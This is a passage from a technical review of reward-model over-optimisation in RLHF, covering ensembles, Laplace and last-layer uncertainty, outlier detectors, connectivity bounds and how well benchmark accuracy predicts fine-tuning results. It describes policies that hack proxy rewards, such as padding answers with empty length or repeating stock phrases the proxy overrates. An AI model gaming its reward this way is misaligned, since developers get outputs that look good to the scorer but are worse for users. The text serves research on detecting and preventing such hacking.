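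On Reddit summaries with a one-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the method raised the win rate from 21.0% to 60.0%. The proxy's accuracy on the policy's responses stayed around 60%, while under ordinary GRPO it fell towards 50%. On AlpacaFarm, the win rate rose from 26.9% to 48.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and from 42.3% to 50.8% for a 3-billion-parameter policy. On Reddit summaries, the method did not help the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which scored 66.0% with it and 66.9% without it.

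The low baseline of 21.0% accounts for part of the most striking gain. Ordinary GRPO reached 62.2% in the gradient regularisation experiments, which used the same policy size, task and gold model but a stronger KL penalty. The two sets of experiments may differ in other ways, such as the amount of preference data, but a well-chosen KL penalty might achieve much of the improvement. The new method does not replace that penalty, since the gold reward still collapsed when the penalty was very weak. The team also chose each method's settings by win rate under the gold model, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

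A large radius means that the sign is stable, but the sign can still be wrong. For example, if the head weights length heavily, a long answer can have a large advantage that no small change to the head would reverse. The radius also treats all directions of change to the head as equally plausible, whereas methods such as the Laplace approximation use the training data to estimate which directions are uncertain.

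## Uncertainty and distance from the training data

A reward model scores any text, whether or not its training data contained anything similar, and the score doesn't show which is the case. A preference probability of 0.5 can mean that the model has learned from many comparisons that two responses are equally good, or that it has learned nothing relevant about either. Several diagnostics try to measure how much evidence supports a score. Most need no new labels, so a developer can compute them on the policy's responses throughout fine-tuning.

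### Disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same preference pairs with different random seeds. Where the data determine the score, the members should agree, and elsewhere chance should push them apart. A common way to use this is to give the policy

average score − γ · (variance of the members' scores)

where γ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three members score one response 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 1, 3 and 5. The second has the higher average, 3 against 2, but its variance is 2.67. With γ = 0.5 its penalised score is 1.67, below the first response's 2.00.

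Raw scores from different ensemble members are not directly comparable, because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves an additive constant undetermined. Two members whose scores differ only by a constant of 10 make identical predictions, yet the variance between their raw scores is 25 for every answer. Subtracting each member's score for a fixed reference answer removes this false disagreement.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues tested ensembles using a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues did. They combined the members' scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or penalising disagreement, and found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, but did not eliminate it, because the members shared some errors that the policy could exploit.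 Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

The main objection to ensembles is that their members can share errors. Suppose each member's error has a shared part and an independent part, each with variance 1. A single model's error then has variance 2. Averaging five members reduces this to 1.2, but no number of members can bring it below 1. Disagreement reflects only the independent part, so if every member scores a padded, empty answer at about 5, the variance between their scores is close to zero, and so is the penalty.

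Ensembles also take more compute, since every member must score every response. Sharing one network and training a separate LoRA adapter for each member saves memory, but it makes the members more alike. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) reports in its review of earlier work that LoRA ensembles did about as well as full ones in best-of-n selection, while ensembles that differed only in the last layer helped little.

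### Uncertainty from the last layer

A single reward model can provide an uncertainty estimate if one treats its representations as fixed and asks how well the training data determine the weights of the linear head. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the quadratic form

U = b √( hᵀ M⁻¹ h ),  with M = λI + Σ hᵢhᵢᵀ

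Here h is the new response's representation, the sum runs over every chosen and rejected response in the training data, λ is a small constant that makes M invertible, and b depends on the dataset and the desired level of confidence. M measures how much training data lie in each direction, and its inverse makes U large in directions with little data.

Suppose a representation has two coordinates and, across the training responses, the squared first coordinates sum to 99, the squared second coordinates sum to 3, and the products of the two sum to zero. With λ = 1, M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response at (2, 0) has U = 0.2b, while one at (0, 2), equally far from the origin, has U = 1.0b. Even a response at (6, 0) has a U of only 0.6b. The same distance therefore gives a larger U in directions where the training data are sparse.

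The developer can compute M⁻¹ once and reuse it, so each new response takes very little computation. The theoretical justification is weaker. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in the score is at most U plus a constant, but the proof assumes an infinitely wide network, and the constant doesn't help tell a familiar response from an unfamiliar one.

#### What it predicted

They tested the estimate on Anthropic's assistant dialogues and on Reddit summaries, with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model as the gold reward model and 7-billion-parameter models as the proxy and the policy. Every ten steps of PPO, they recorded the policy's responses, both rewards and the uncertainty U. On both datasets, U rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. They also measured the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together have roughly as many parameters as the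 single proxy. On the summaries, this disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, even with five models.

That result is better than the ensemble's, but it is incomplete evidence for a warning signal. Both U and the gap tend to grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, so a count of training steps might track the gap as well. A stricter test would compare responses from the same step and check whether those with a larger U have larger errors.

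The team then used the estimate in training, with reward models trained on human preferences. One version subtracts a penalty from each response's score. Another, AdvPO, searches for the plausible head that is worst for the policy as a whole and trains the policy against it. The difference matters when errors cancel between responses. In the two-coordinate example, responses at (0, 2) and (0, −2) both have U = 1.0b, so the first version penalises both. But no single mistake in the head can overrate both, because a weight error that raises one score lowers the other. AdvPO also measures the policy's responses against reference answers, which removes the undetermined constant for each prompt.

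The table gives the shares of comparisons that the first-named method won and lost, as judged by GPT-4 together with human labellers. Nearly all the rest were ties.

| Comparison | Dialogues, won / lost | Summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response against plain PPO | 33.5% / 27.0% | 50% / 30% |
| Penalty on each response against the 3B ensemble | 39.5% / 31.0% | 64% / 26% |
| AdvPO against plain PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
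| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |

AdvPO's most impressive result is its 57-point lead over PPO on summarisation, but the lead shrinks to 16 points when PPO also has the reference summaries. Much of the lead therefore seems to come from good reference summaries rather than from the uncertainty estimate.

#### A gap in the formula

M is a sum over individual responses, but the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences within a pair. Suppose one coordinate measures length, lengths vary widely between prompts, and the two responses in each training pair are always equally long. The comparisons then contain no information about the head's weight on length, but M still has a large entry for length, so U is small for a long response. Real pairs are rarely matched this exactly, but any property that tends to be the same within pairs will look better supported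 by the data than it is.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation avoids this problem because it starts from the loss itself. It treats the trained parameters as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution of plausible values, which is narrow where the loss curves sharply and wide where it is nearly flat. Yang and colleagues apply it to the LoRA adapters of a reward model:

1. Train the adapters in the usual way, with a penalty on large weights.
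2. Compute the Hessian of the penalised loss at the trained values.
3. Invert it to get Σ, the covariance matrix of the plausible values.
4. For a new response, compute the gradient g of its score with respect to the adapter parameters. The variance of the score is Λ = gᵀΣg.
5. Subtract kΛ or k√Λ from the score, where k sets the size of the penalty.

For example, if two parameters have curvatures of 100 and 4, their variances are 0.01 and 0.25. A response with g = (1, 1) has a variance of 0.26, or a standard deviation of 0.51 points. When only the linear head is uncertain, g is the representation h, and √Λ has the same form as U. But for the head the Hessian is

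λI + Σ σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) (h⁺ − h⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻)ᵀ

so a property that never differs within a pair adds nothing to it, and its weight stays uncertain.

A pair ranked correctly by 5 points adds only about a thirtieth as much curvature as an otherwise identical pair ranked correctly by 1 point. This low curvature makes the model look better on a measure of flatness, but in the Laplace approximation it indicates a lack of evidence.

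In the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the training pairs for a 70-million-parameter proxy, and a 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. When Yang and colleagues used the ordinary proxy to select the best of n responses, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. The Laplace penalty lowered proxy scores most at large n, where over-optimisation was worst, and gave better gold scores. An ensemble also did clearly better than the single proxy, and applying the Laplace penalty to the ensemble did better still. Yang and colleagues also claim the method works in RLHF, but their main results are for best-of-n selection.

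The objection to ensembles also applies to the combined method. Its formula for the variance of the average assumes that the members' errors are independent, so it gives 0.2 for five members with a variance of 1 each. If the errors were entirely shared, the true variance would still be 1.

### Choosing what to label

An uncertainty estimate that is too rough to predict failure might still show where new labels would be useful. In *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) collect the responses that a policy writes during fine-tuning and keep the half on which a LoRA ensemble disagrees most. Of these, they keep the half with the greatest influence on a validation set, as estimated from gradients. GPT-4 rates the remaining quarter from 1 to 5. The team retrains the reward models on these ratings, then retrains the policy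 on the new reward. They added the influence step because they observed that not all highly uncertain responses were valuable for retraining.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses the Laplace approximation to decide which comparisons to request. It applies the approximation only to the head, whose roughly 512 parameters are few enough to compute an exact Hessian. In a test on a standard mathematical optimisation problem, choosing comparisons by uncertainty alone was less efficient than choosing them by an equal mixture of uncertainty and likely quality.

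Both methods collect labels where the model's uncertainty is high. The first discards the half of the responses on which the ensemble members disagree least, so GPT-4 never rates a response that every member overrates by the same amount.

### Detectors of unfamiliar text

A developer who uses someone else's reward model may see only its scores. For this case LeVine and colleagues adapted the energy score, which researchers use to detect unfamiliar inputs to classifiers. For two responses with scores r₁ and r₂, it is

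S = −log( e^r₁ + e^r₂ )

A classifier learns to give a high output to inputs that resemble its training examples of a class, so a low S should indicate familiar text. The researchers tested whether S could separate the original English summaries from translated ones:

| What they translated | Area under the ROC curve | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Prompts | 63.1% | 71.5% |
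| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

The false positive rate is measured at a threshold that correctly identifies 95% of the other class. These results are weak for a change as obvious as a different language. With random word changes, detection improved with heavier damage, so it was least reliable on lightly damaged responses, where the reward model was most overconfident.

The energy score S also fits reward models poorly in theory. Adding 100 to the rewards of both responses lowers S by 100 without changing the predicted preference. During fine-tuning, a policy learns to write responses with high rewards, which lower S, so over-optimised text would look more familiar than the training data by this measure. LeVine and colleagues did not test their detector on a policy trained against the reward.

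#### Outliers in a compressed representation

Miao and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, looked for signs of over-optimisation in the policy's responses. They trained their reward model with an information bottleneck, an objective that keeps the information that helps predict preferences and discards the rest. They observed that over-optimised responses were outliers in the resulting compressed space. Their Cluster Separation Index groups the policy's responses into clusters and sums each cluster's distance to the nearest response from the supervised model, weighting larger clusters more heavily. They treat a sudden rise in the index as a warning of over-optimisation.

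A 2025 follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaces the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance, a quadratic form like U but measured from the average of the supervised model's responses. The share of the policy's responses that are statistical outliers indicates how severe the hacking is, and the paper proposes using this share to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

These signals need no labels and describe on-policy responses, which are the right distribution to examine. But they measure distance from the supervised model, which also grows when the policy improves. The bottleneck also can't be relied on to remove a bias such as length, because length helps predict the label in many preference datasets.

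#### A reward model that outputs its own confidence

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, by Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), trains a reward model to output its confidence directly. The model takes up to 16 example comparisons and gives each response a utility and a confidence. The utilities determine the preference probability as usual. The sum of the confidences, τ, sets how narrowly the model's belief is concentrated around that probability. A penalty keeps the belief from moving too far from complete ignorance, and weakens as the number of examples increases. Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% to 70.8% with more examples in the prompt.

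Whether τ would reveal an unfamiliar response is a separate matter, and the theory gives a reason for doubt. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss on a training pair is lowest at

τ = 2 + N/λ

where λ is the initial weight of the penalty. At λ = 0.5, the best τ is 4 with one example and 34 with sixteen. The pair itself doesn't appear in the formula, so the loss rewards the same confidence for an easy comparison and an obscure one. If τ did turn out lower on unfamiliar responses, that would be a by-product of how the network extrapolates rather than something it was trained to do.

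### Margin and connectivity

All the methods so far examine one response or one policy at a time. Pukdee and colleagues ask whether a whole set of training comparisons contains the information needed for a given set of test comparisons. Their answer depends on the margins, or score differences, between responses, since a moderate error doesn't reverse a wide margin. It also depends on connectivity, or how well the training comparisons link the responses the model must rank.

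#### Four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and labellers compare only A with B and C with D. They prefer A to B 73.1% of the time and C to D 73.1% of the time, so each winner should score one point more than its rival. All of these scores then fit the data perfectly:

| A | B | C | D | Implied ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A and C tied, then B and D tied |
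| 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 | C, D, A, B |

More labels of the same kind would measure the two one-point gaps more precisely but would never show whether B is better than C. A few comparisons of B with C would put the two pairs on the same scale. If people also prefer B to C 73.1% of the time, the scores of A, B, C and D must be 3, 2, 1 and 0, up to an added constant.

Connectivity quantifies this using a ratio that compares two scoring functions the model could represent. The numerator is the average squared difference between their margins on the training comparisons, and the denominator is the variance of the difference between their scores on the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio for any two such functions. It is zero if two functions can agree on every training comparison and still disagree at test time, as the functions in the table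 do.

When each response has its own free score, connectivity equals the number of responses times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records how often each pair is compared. For the four responses this gives:

| Comparisons collected | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| A–B and C–D, equally often | 0 |
| The same, with 1% of comparisons on B–C | 0.04 |
| A–B, B–C and C–D, equally often | 0.78 |
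| All six pairs, equally often | 2.67 |

Reward models learn weights on features that many responses share, rather than a separate score for each response, so a comparison on one prompt constrains the weights used for all prompts. This is why they can learn from language datasets even though most prompts have only a few responses and no comparison links two prompts.

For a linear head, it therefore matters whether the training pairs differ in the same directions as the test pairs. Suppose length and correctness are uncorrelated, and their squared differences average 1 for length and 0.01 for correctness in the training pairs, but 1 for both in the test pairs. Connectivity is then 0.01 if its denominator is the average squared difference on the test pairs, as in the version Pukdee and colleagues use for real data. The calculation uses the responses but not the labels, so a developer could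 do it before paying anyone to label the pairs.

#### The error bound

A learned score ranks a pair correctly if the error in its margin is smaller than the true margin. For any threshold k, this leads to

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k) − C / (k² · connectivity)

The bound holds with high probability. C is smaller when there are more training pairs and larger when the model is more flexible. Suppose C = 0.1 and 90% of the test pairs have a true margin of at least 1. At a connectivity of 1, accuracy is at least 80%. At 0.5, the guarantee drops to 70%, and at 0.1 the right-hand side is negative, so the bound guarantees nothing for this choice of k. If the margins were twice as wide, the guarantee at a connectivity of 1 would rise to 87.5%.

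The simple form assumes that the data follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward model can represent the true scores. The hidden constants are also large. If scores can range from −5 to 5, one factor in C is about 22,000. The bound still shows which quantities matter, but constants this large prevent it from predicting an actual accuracy.

In a synthetic test with 16 items and a known true score, Pukdee and colleagues varied how they chose the rejected responses. Choosing mostly very bad or mostly very good ones lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing responses to raise connectivity helped only when the true margins were already wide enough.

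#### Four preference datasets

The test on real data used the four linear heads mentioned earlier, whose learned margins alone did not explain their accuracy. The team trained each head on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many safety comparisons, SHP comes from Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. All four heads were tested on UltraFeedback's test pairs.

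| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP produced the narrowest margins but had higher accuracy than both safety datasets, which its higher connectivity may explain. UltraFeedback had lower connectivity than SHP but wider margins, and its accuracy was the highest. PKU-SafeRLHF fits this pattern less well, since it had narrower margins and lower connectivity than HH-RLHF but matched its accuracy.

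With only four datasets, two explanatory quantities could account for almost any pattern. UltraFeedback would also be expected to do best because the test pairs came from it. The table shows the margins the heads learned, but the bound concerns the true margins, and a head can have wide margins and still rank pairs wrongly.

Under the definition used here, connectivity is 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution. UltraFeedback's training pairs should therefore have a connectivity close to 1, but the measured value is about 0.0009, which is lower than SHP's. This may be because the measure depends on the worst of 4,096 directions, which is hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs. The ordering of the datasets may still be informative, but the values don't measure distribution shift on an absolute scale.

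Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the test labels, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model. Skywork-Reward-V2 and the representations both come from 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, so they may share some biases. Training only a linear head is also a limitation, though a smaller one for finding bad datasets. A more flexible model can represent more pairs of functions that agree in training and disagree at test time, so its connectivity can't be higher than the linear head's. If connectivity is poor for the head, it is therefore poor for the full model too, but it may also be poor for the full model when the head's is good.

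### Confident errors on familiar text

Some reward hacking ought to be easy for these methods to catch because it produces responses unlike almost anything in a preference dataset. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the policy answered a question about a charitable company with a long string of phrases about ensuring integrity and quality. The proxy reward model gave this response a score of 7.1, while the gold model gave it −0.9.

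A fluent answer with some padding is much harder to detect. Suppose the responses in each training pair differed by one unit of length, and the longer one won 73.1% of the time because the extra length usually contained something useful. The reward model learns a weight of 1 on length. With 1,000 such pairs, the Laplace approximation gives that weight a standard deviation of about 0.07. The policy then learns to add a unit of empty padding. Many answers in the training data are at least as long as the padded answer, and the reward model scores it 1.00 ± 0.07 points higher than the unpadded version.

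Collecting 100,000 pairs of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty to 0.007 but would not change the error. Ensemble members trained on those pairs would all learn the same weight, and connectivity would be high because the training pairs differ in length just as the new ones do. The training data provide plenty of evidence about length, but the model can't detect that they lack pairs separating length from usefulness if its representation doesn't separate the two.

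The same applies to two programs that differ by one letter. If their representations nearly coincide, every measure of distance places the faulty program as close to the training data as the correct one and flags neither.

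## Whether held-out accuracy predicts the result of fine-tuning

Several teams have used many reward models for fine-tuning or best-of-n selection and checked whether the more accurate ones gave better results. Held-out accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n selection fairly well and those of reinforcement learning less reliably.

### How strong the correlation is

In a controlled experiment, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model in turn played the part of the true reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gives 90 combinations. For each one, the team measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and the share of the possible gain that its policy achieved:

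share = [ J(proxy policy) − J(start) ] / [ J(gold policy) − J(start) ]

Here J is a policy's average true reward, and the gold policy is the one trained directly on the true reward with the same settings. If the starting policy averages 1.0, the gold policy 3.0 and the proxy policy 2.5, the share is 0.75.

The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy still differed considerably. A developer who always picks the most accurate proxy can be scored 1 if the resulting policy is the best of the nine, 1/2 if it is second best, and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, while picking at random would give 0.31.

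Flipping labels at random produces a simple kind of error, though, and real reward models also share biases such as a preference for longer responses. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested nine popular reward models, using human votes as the ground truth. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the team paired the response it scored highest with another drawn at random, and fine-tuned Llama on these pairs with DPO. They then put the nine fine-tuned models on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

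The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, so on the usual Elo scale the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time. Llama without the extra fine-tuning scored 1178. Four of the nine policies scored slightly lower, within the margin of error, so fine-tuning against those four reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect.

Frick and colleagues compared these results with 12 metrics in 12 domains. Some metrics used 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena, and others used questions with checkable answers. Plain accuracy on the earlier votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank 20 language models by overall quality had almost no predictive value. The team suggests that this ranking averages away too much detail. A reward model can also do well on it by recognising which language model wrote a response, the shortcut that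 Verhoeven and colleagues found.

With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, even before allowing for the number of metrics tried. The accuracy test also closely resembled the fine-tuning experiment. The same website supplied the votes for the accuracy test and the final votes on the fine-tuned models, and 7,000 of the 8,000 fine-tuning prompts came from the pool of votes used to build the test. The correlation fell slightly when the team adjusted the final votes for style, so a taste for certain styles shared by both sets of voters may account for part of it.

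The largest comparison is in *RewardBench 2*, which used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection and 17 for PPO. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 reward models on mathematics, where an answer key supplies the ground truth. The table gives Pearson correlations between accuracy and the result.

| Study | Reward models | Use | Ground truth | Correlation |
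|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| *RewardBench 2* | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| *RewardBench 2* | 17 | PPO | Nine benchmarks | Low |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 | PPO | Correct answers | About 0.91 for the best test design |

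These figures are not strictly comparable. A pool that includes some very poor reward models will show a higher correlation than a pool of good ones, because the poor ones are easy to identify. The last row also gives the correlation for only the best of 16 ways of measuring accuracy.

### Choosing the test pairs

Kim and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of test pairs make accuracy informative. They first measured how far each reward model led best-of-n selection astray. Using the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues, they fitted one curve to the proxy reward and another to the true reward as n rose to 1,024, and defined

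degree of over-optimisation = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true-reward curve)

A value of zero means the proxy reward and the true reward rise together. The measure needs over 500,000 generated responses per reward model, so the team looked for a set of test pairs that would predict it with less effort. The table shows six of their 16 designs. The last two columns give r², the share of the variation in over-optimisation that accuracy explains, for two policies.

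| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
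| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* found that accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, whose design is in the first row, was only weakly related to the results of optimised policies. The solutions written by people averaged 219 tokens and the step-by-step versions averaged 407, so a reward model could separate many pairs by length. Accuracy predicted policy results much better when both solutions looked machine-written and the incorrect ones came from many models.

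The same approach worked less well outside mathematics. With nine reward models and best-of-16 selection, the new design predicted results on code better than RewardBench or RM-Bench. On safety, its rank correlation was just above 0.6, but r² was not significant. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the safety results, so choosing a reward model by its RM-Bench score would have been worse than choosing at random.

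#### The quality of the responses

How well accuracy predicts the result also depends on the quality of the responses in the test pairs. Wen and colleagues sorted many responses to each prompt by true reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted results best when the chosen response was of middling quality and the rejected one was poor. For PPO, it did so when the chosen response was excellent and the rejected one middling. They suggest that PPO optimises harder and moves the policy towards better responses, so the reward model's ability to rank those matters most. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' argument about errors among the highest-scoring responses.

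Surprisingly, using responses from the policy's own starting model did not reliably improve prediction. For PPO, the rank correlation rose from 0.61 with RewardBench's original responses to 0.65 with the starting model's, a difference within the error bars. For best-of-n, it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The experimental design may explain this, since randomly flipping labels should weaken a reward model equally on text from any source. The starting model's responses are also on-policy only at the beginning of PPO.

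#### The prompts

Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts. Under PPO, mathematics accuracy had a correlation of only 0.15 with the mathematics results, lower than accuracy on any other category. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one type of prompt affects the policy's answers to others.

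They also replaced some of the test prompts with paraphrases. This made little difference for best-of-n, but for PPO the correlation kept falling as they paraphrased more prompts. In 2026, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* likewise found that accuracy on the prompts used for fine-tuning was the more reliable guide.

Frick and colleagues add that a reward model's weakest category can be more informative than its average. When they summarised each reward model by a low quantile of its accuracy across categories such as coding and hard prompts, the correlation with the human votes reached 0.80. They reason that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. However, the policies in this experiment never trained on their own new responses, so they had less chance to exploit weaknesses than a policy in reinforcement learning would.

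#### More responses or more prompts

Wen and colleagues also tested five responses per prompt instead of two. The rank correlation between accuracy and the result rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With the total number of responses held fixed, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. When the team fixed the number of comparisons and simulated labellers who make mistakes, the benefit for best-of-n shrank quickly as responses were added, and PPO showed no significant benefit.

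The same experiment also measured calibration error, which had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the best-of-n results and 0.06 with the PPO results. Calibration error would therefore have been almost no help to a developer choosing among similar reward models.

#### Benchmarks that developers aim for

A benchmark can also become less informative once developers use it to choose reward models. Frick and colleagues picked their nine reward models partly for high RewardBench scores, and among these nine, models with higher scores tended to produce worse policies. The narrow range of scores could explain the lack of a correlation, but a negative correlation suggests that some of the gains among top-scoring models were specific to the benchmark. *RewardBench 2* gives some support for this, because scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less well for other developers' reward models than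 for those the team had trained itself. The team suggests that the other developers may have tuned their models to the old benchmark.

Kim and colleagues warn against designing tests to match their own measure, the degree of over-optimisation. One test design explained about 90% of the variation in over-optimisation but only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A simpler explanation is that they measured over-optimisation with best-of-n, so a test that matches it very closely is a test for best-of-n rather than PPO. With 14 reward models, the difference between 74% and 83% could also be due to chance.

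### Why reinforcement learning is harder to predict

In best-of-n selection, the reward model scores responses from a fixed policy, and only the order of the scores matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is therefore always optimal. Accuracy on similar responses measures almost exactly what best-of-n requires. The distribution of selected responses also stays close to the original policy, with a KL divergence of only 1.8 for n = 16.

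In reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n sampling, the policy moves to responses that the test pairs may not represent, and the size of each score difference affects how it moves. The best way to measure accuracy also differs between the two methods. Kim and colleagues compared the average over all pairs with a strict measure that counts a prompt as correct only if every correct solution outscores every incorrect one. The strict measure correlated strongly with best-of-n results but relatively weakly with PPO results. They suggest that PPO needs a stable training signal more than a perfect ranking.

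#### Random errors and systematic errors

Accuracy also says how often a reward model is wrong without saying in what way. In the random-noise model described earlier, a fixed share of each gain in proxy reward is real, and that share depends only on accuracy. Wen and colleagues calculate the relation numerically, but it also has a simple form:

share = sin²( π · (accuracy − 1/2) )

with the angle in radians. An accuracy of 60% gives a share of 10%, 75% gives 50%, and 90% gives 90%. If all errors were of this kind, two reward models with equal accuracy would be equally useful, and more optimisation would always help.

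The experiments did not follow this curve closely. When the reward model trained on clean labels served as the true reward, the true reward hardly fell even under strong best-of-n selection. When a reward model trained with 15% of its labels flipped was used instead, the true reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, though some of these proxies were about as accurate as ones in the first case. The true reward falls only if the proxy's errors grow as selection gets stronger, and accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't distinguish those errors from harmless noise.

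#### Matching the reward model to the policy

The PPO experiments in *RewardBench 2* started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave poor policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave policies about as good as the version of Tulu trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3. The benchmark was therefore mainly useful for ruling out poor reward models.

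Held-out accuracy predicted the result of fine-tuning only when the reward model matched the policy. When the reward model was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, the policy did much worse, even if the reward model was among the best on the benchmark. Both models were fine-tuned from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, so a difference in fine-tuning was enough to hurt performance. Performance also dropped, though less, when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the PPO prompts. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model rather than download the reward model itself.

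The reason the match matters is less clear. The team attributes it to the difference between on-policy and off-policy data. A reward model that starts from the policy's own weights may also represent the policy's responses better, but the experiment does not isolate this. The effect also does not appear in every experiment. In one by Frick and colleagues, a reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family produced the third-best of nine Llama policies, while Skywork's reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B produced no improvement over the original Llama. Frick and colleagues trained their policies with DPO on a fixed set of responses, which may be less demanding.

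The PPO results also use the best checkpoint from each set of runs, chosen by performance on the final tasks, so they show how good a policy can get with a given reward model if training stops at the right time. Two reward models with equally good best checkpoints could still differ greatly in how quickly the policy deteriorates afterwards.

### Reward variance

Even on the right prompts and responses, accuracy leaves out how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write either of two responses. One reward model scores them 0.50 and 0.51, and another scores them 0 and 1, with the better response higher in both cases. Both models have 100% accuracy, and best-of-n selection would pick the same response with either. The variances of their scores are very different:

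first model: ½(0.50 − 0.505)² + ½(0.51 − 0.505)² = 0.000025

second model: ½(0 − 0.5)² + ½(1 − 0.5)² = 0.25

The average reward rises at a rate of p(1 − p)Δ as the policy raises the log-odds of the better response, where p is the probability of that response and Δ is the difference in scores. At p = 0.5, this rate is 0.0025 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. With exact gradients, the same learning rate and no KL penalty, training takes 100 times as long with the first model as with the second.

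A KL penalty limits how much fine-tuning can improve the policy, as well as how quickly. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy writes the better response 55% of the time under the first reward model and almost always under the second.

#### The theorem

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models trained by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO. Let V be the variance of the reward model's scores over the starting policy's responses, averaged over the training prompts. The time T needed to raise the expected reward on any prompt by a given amount then satisfies

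T ≥ C · V^(−1/3)

The constant C depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its parameters. The bound holds for gains in either the proxy reward or the true reward, and accuracy does not appear in it.

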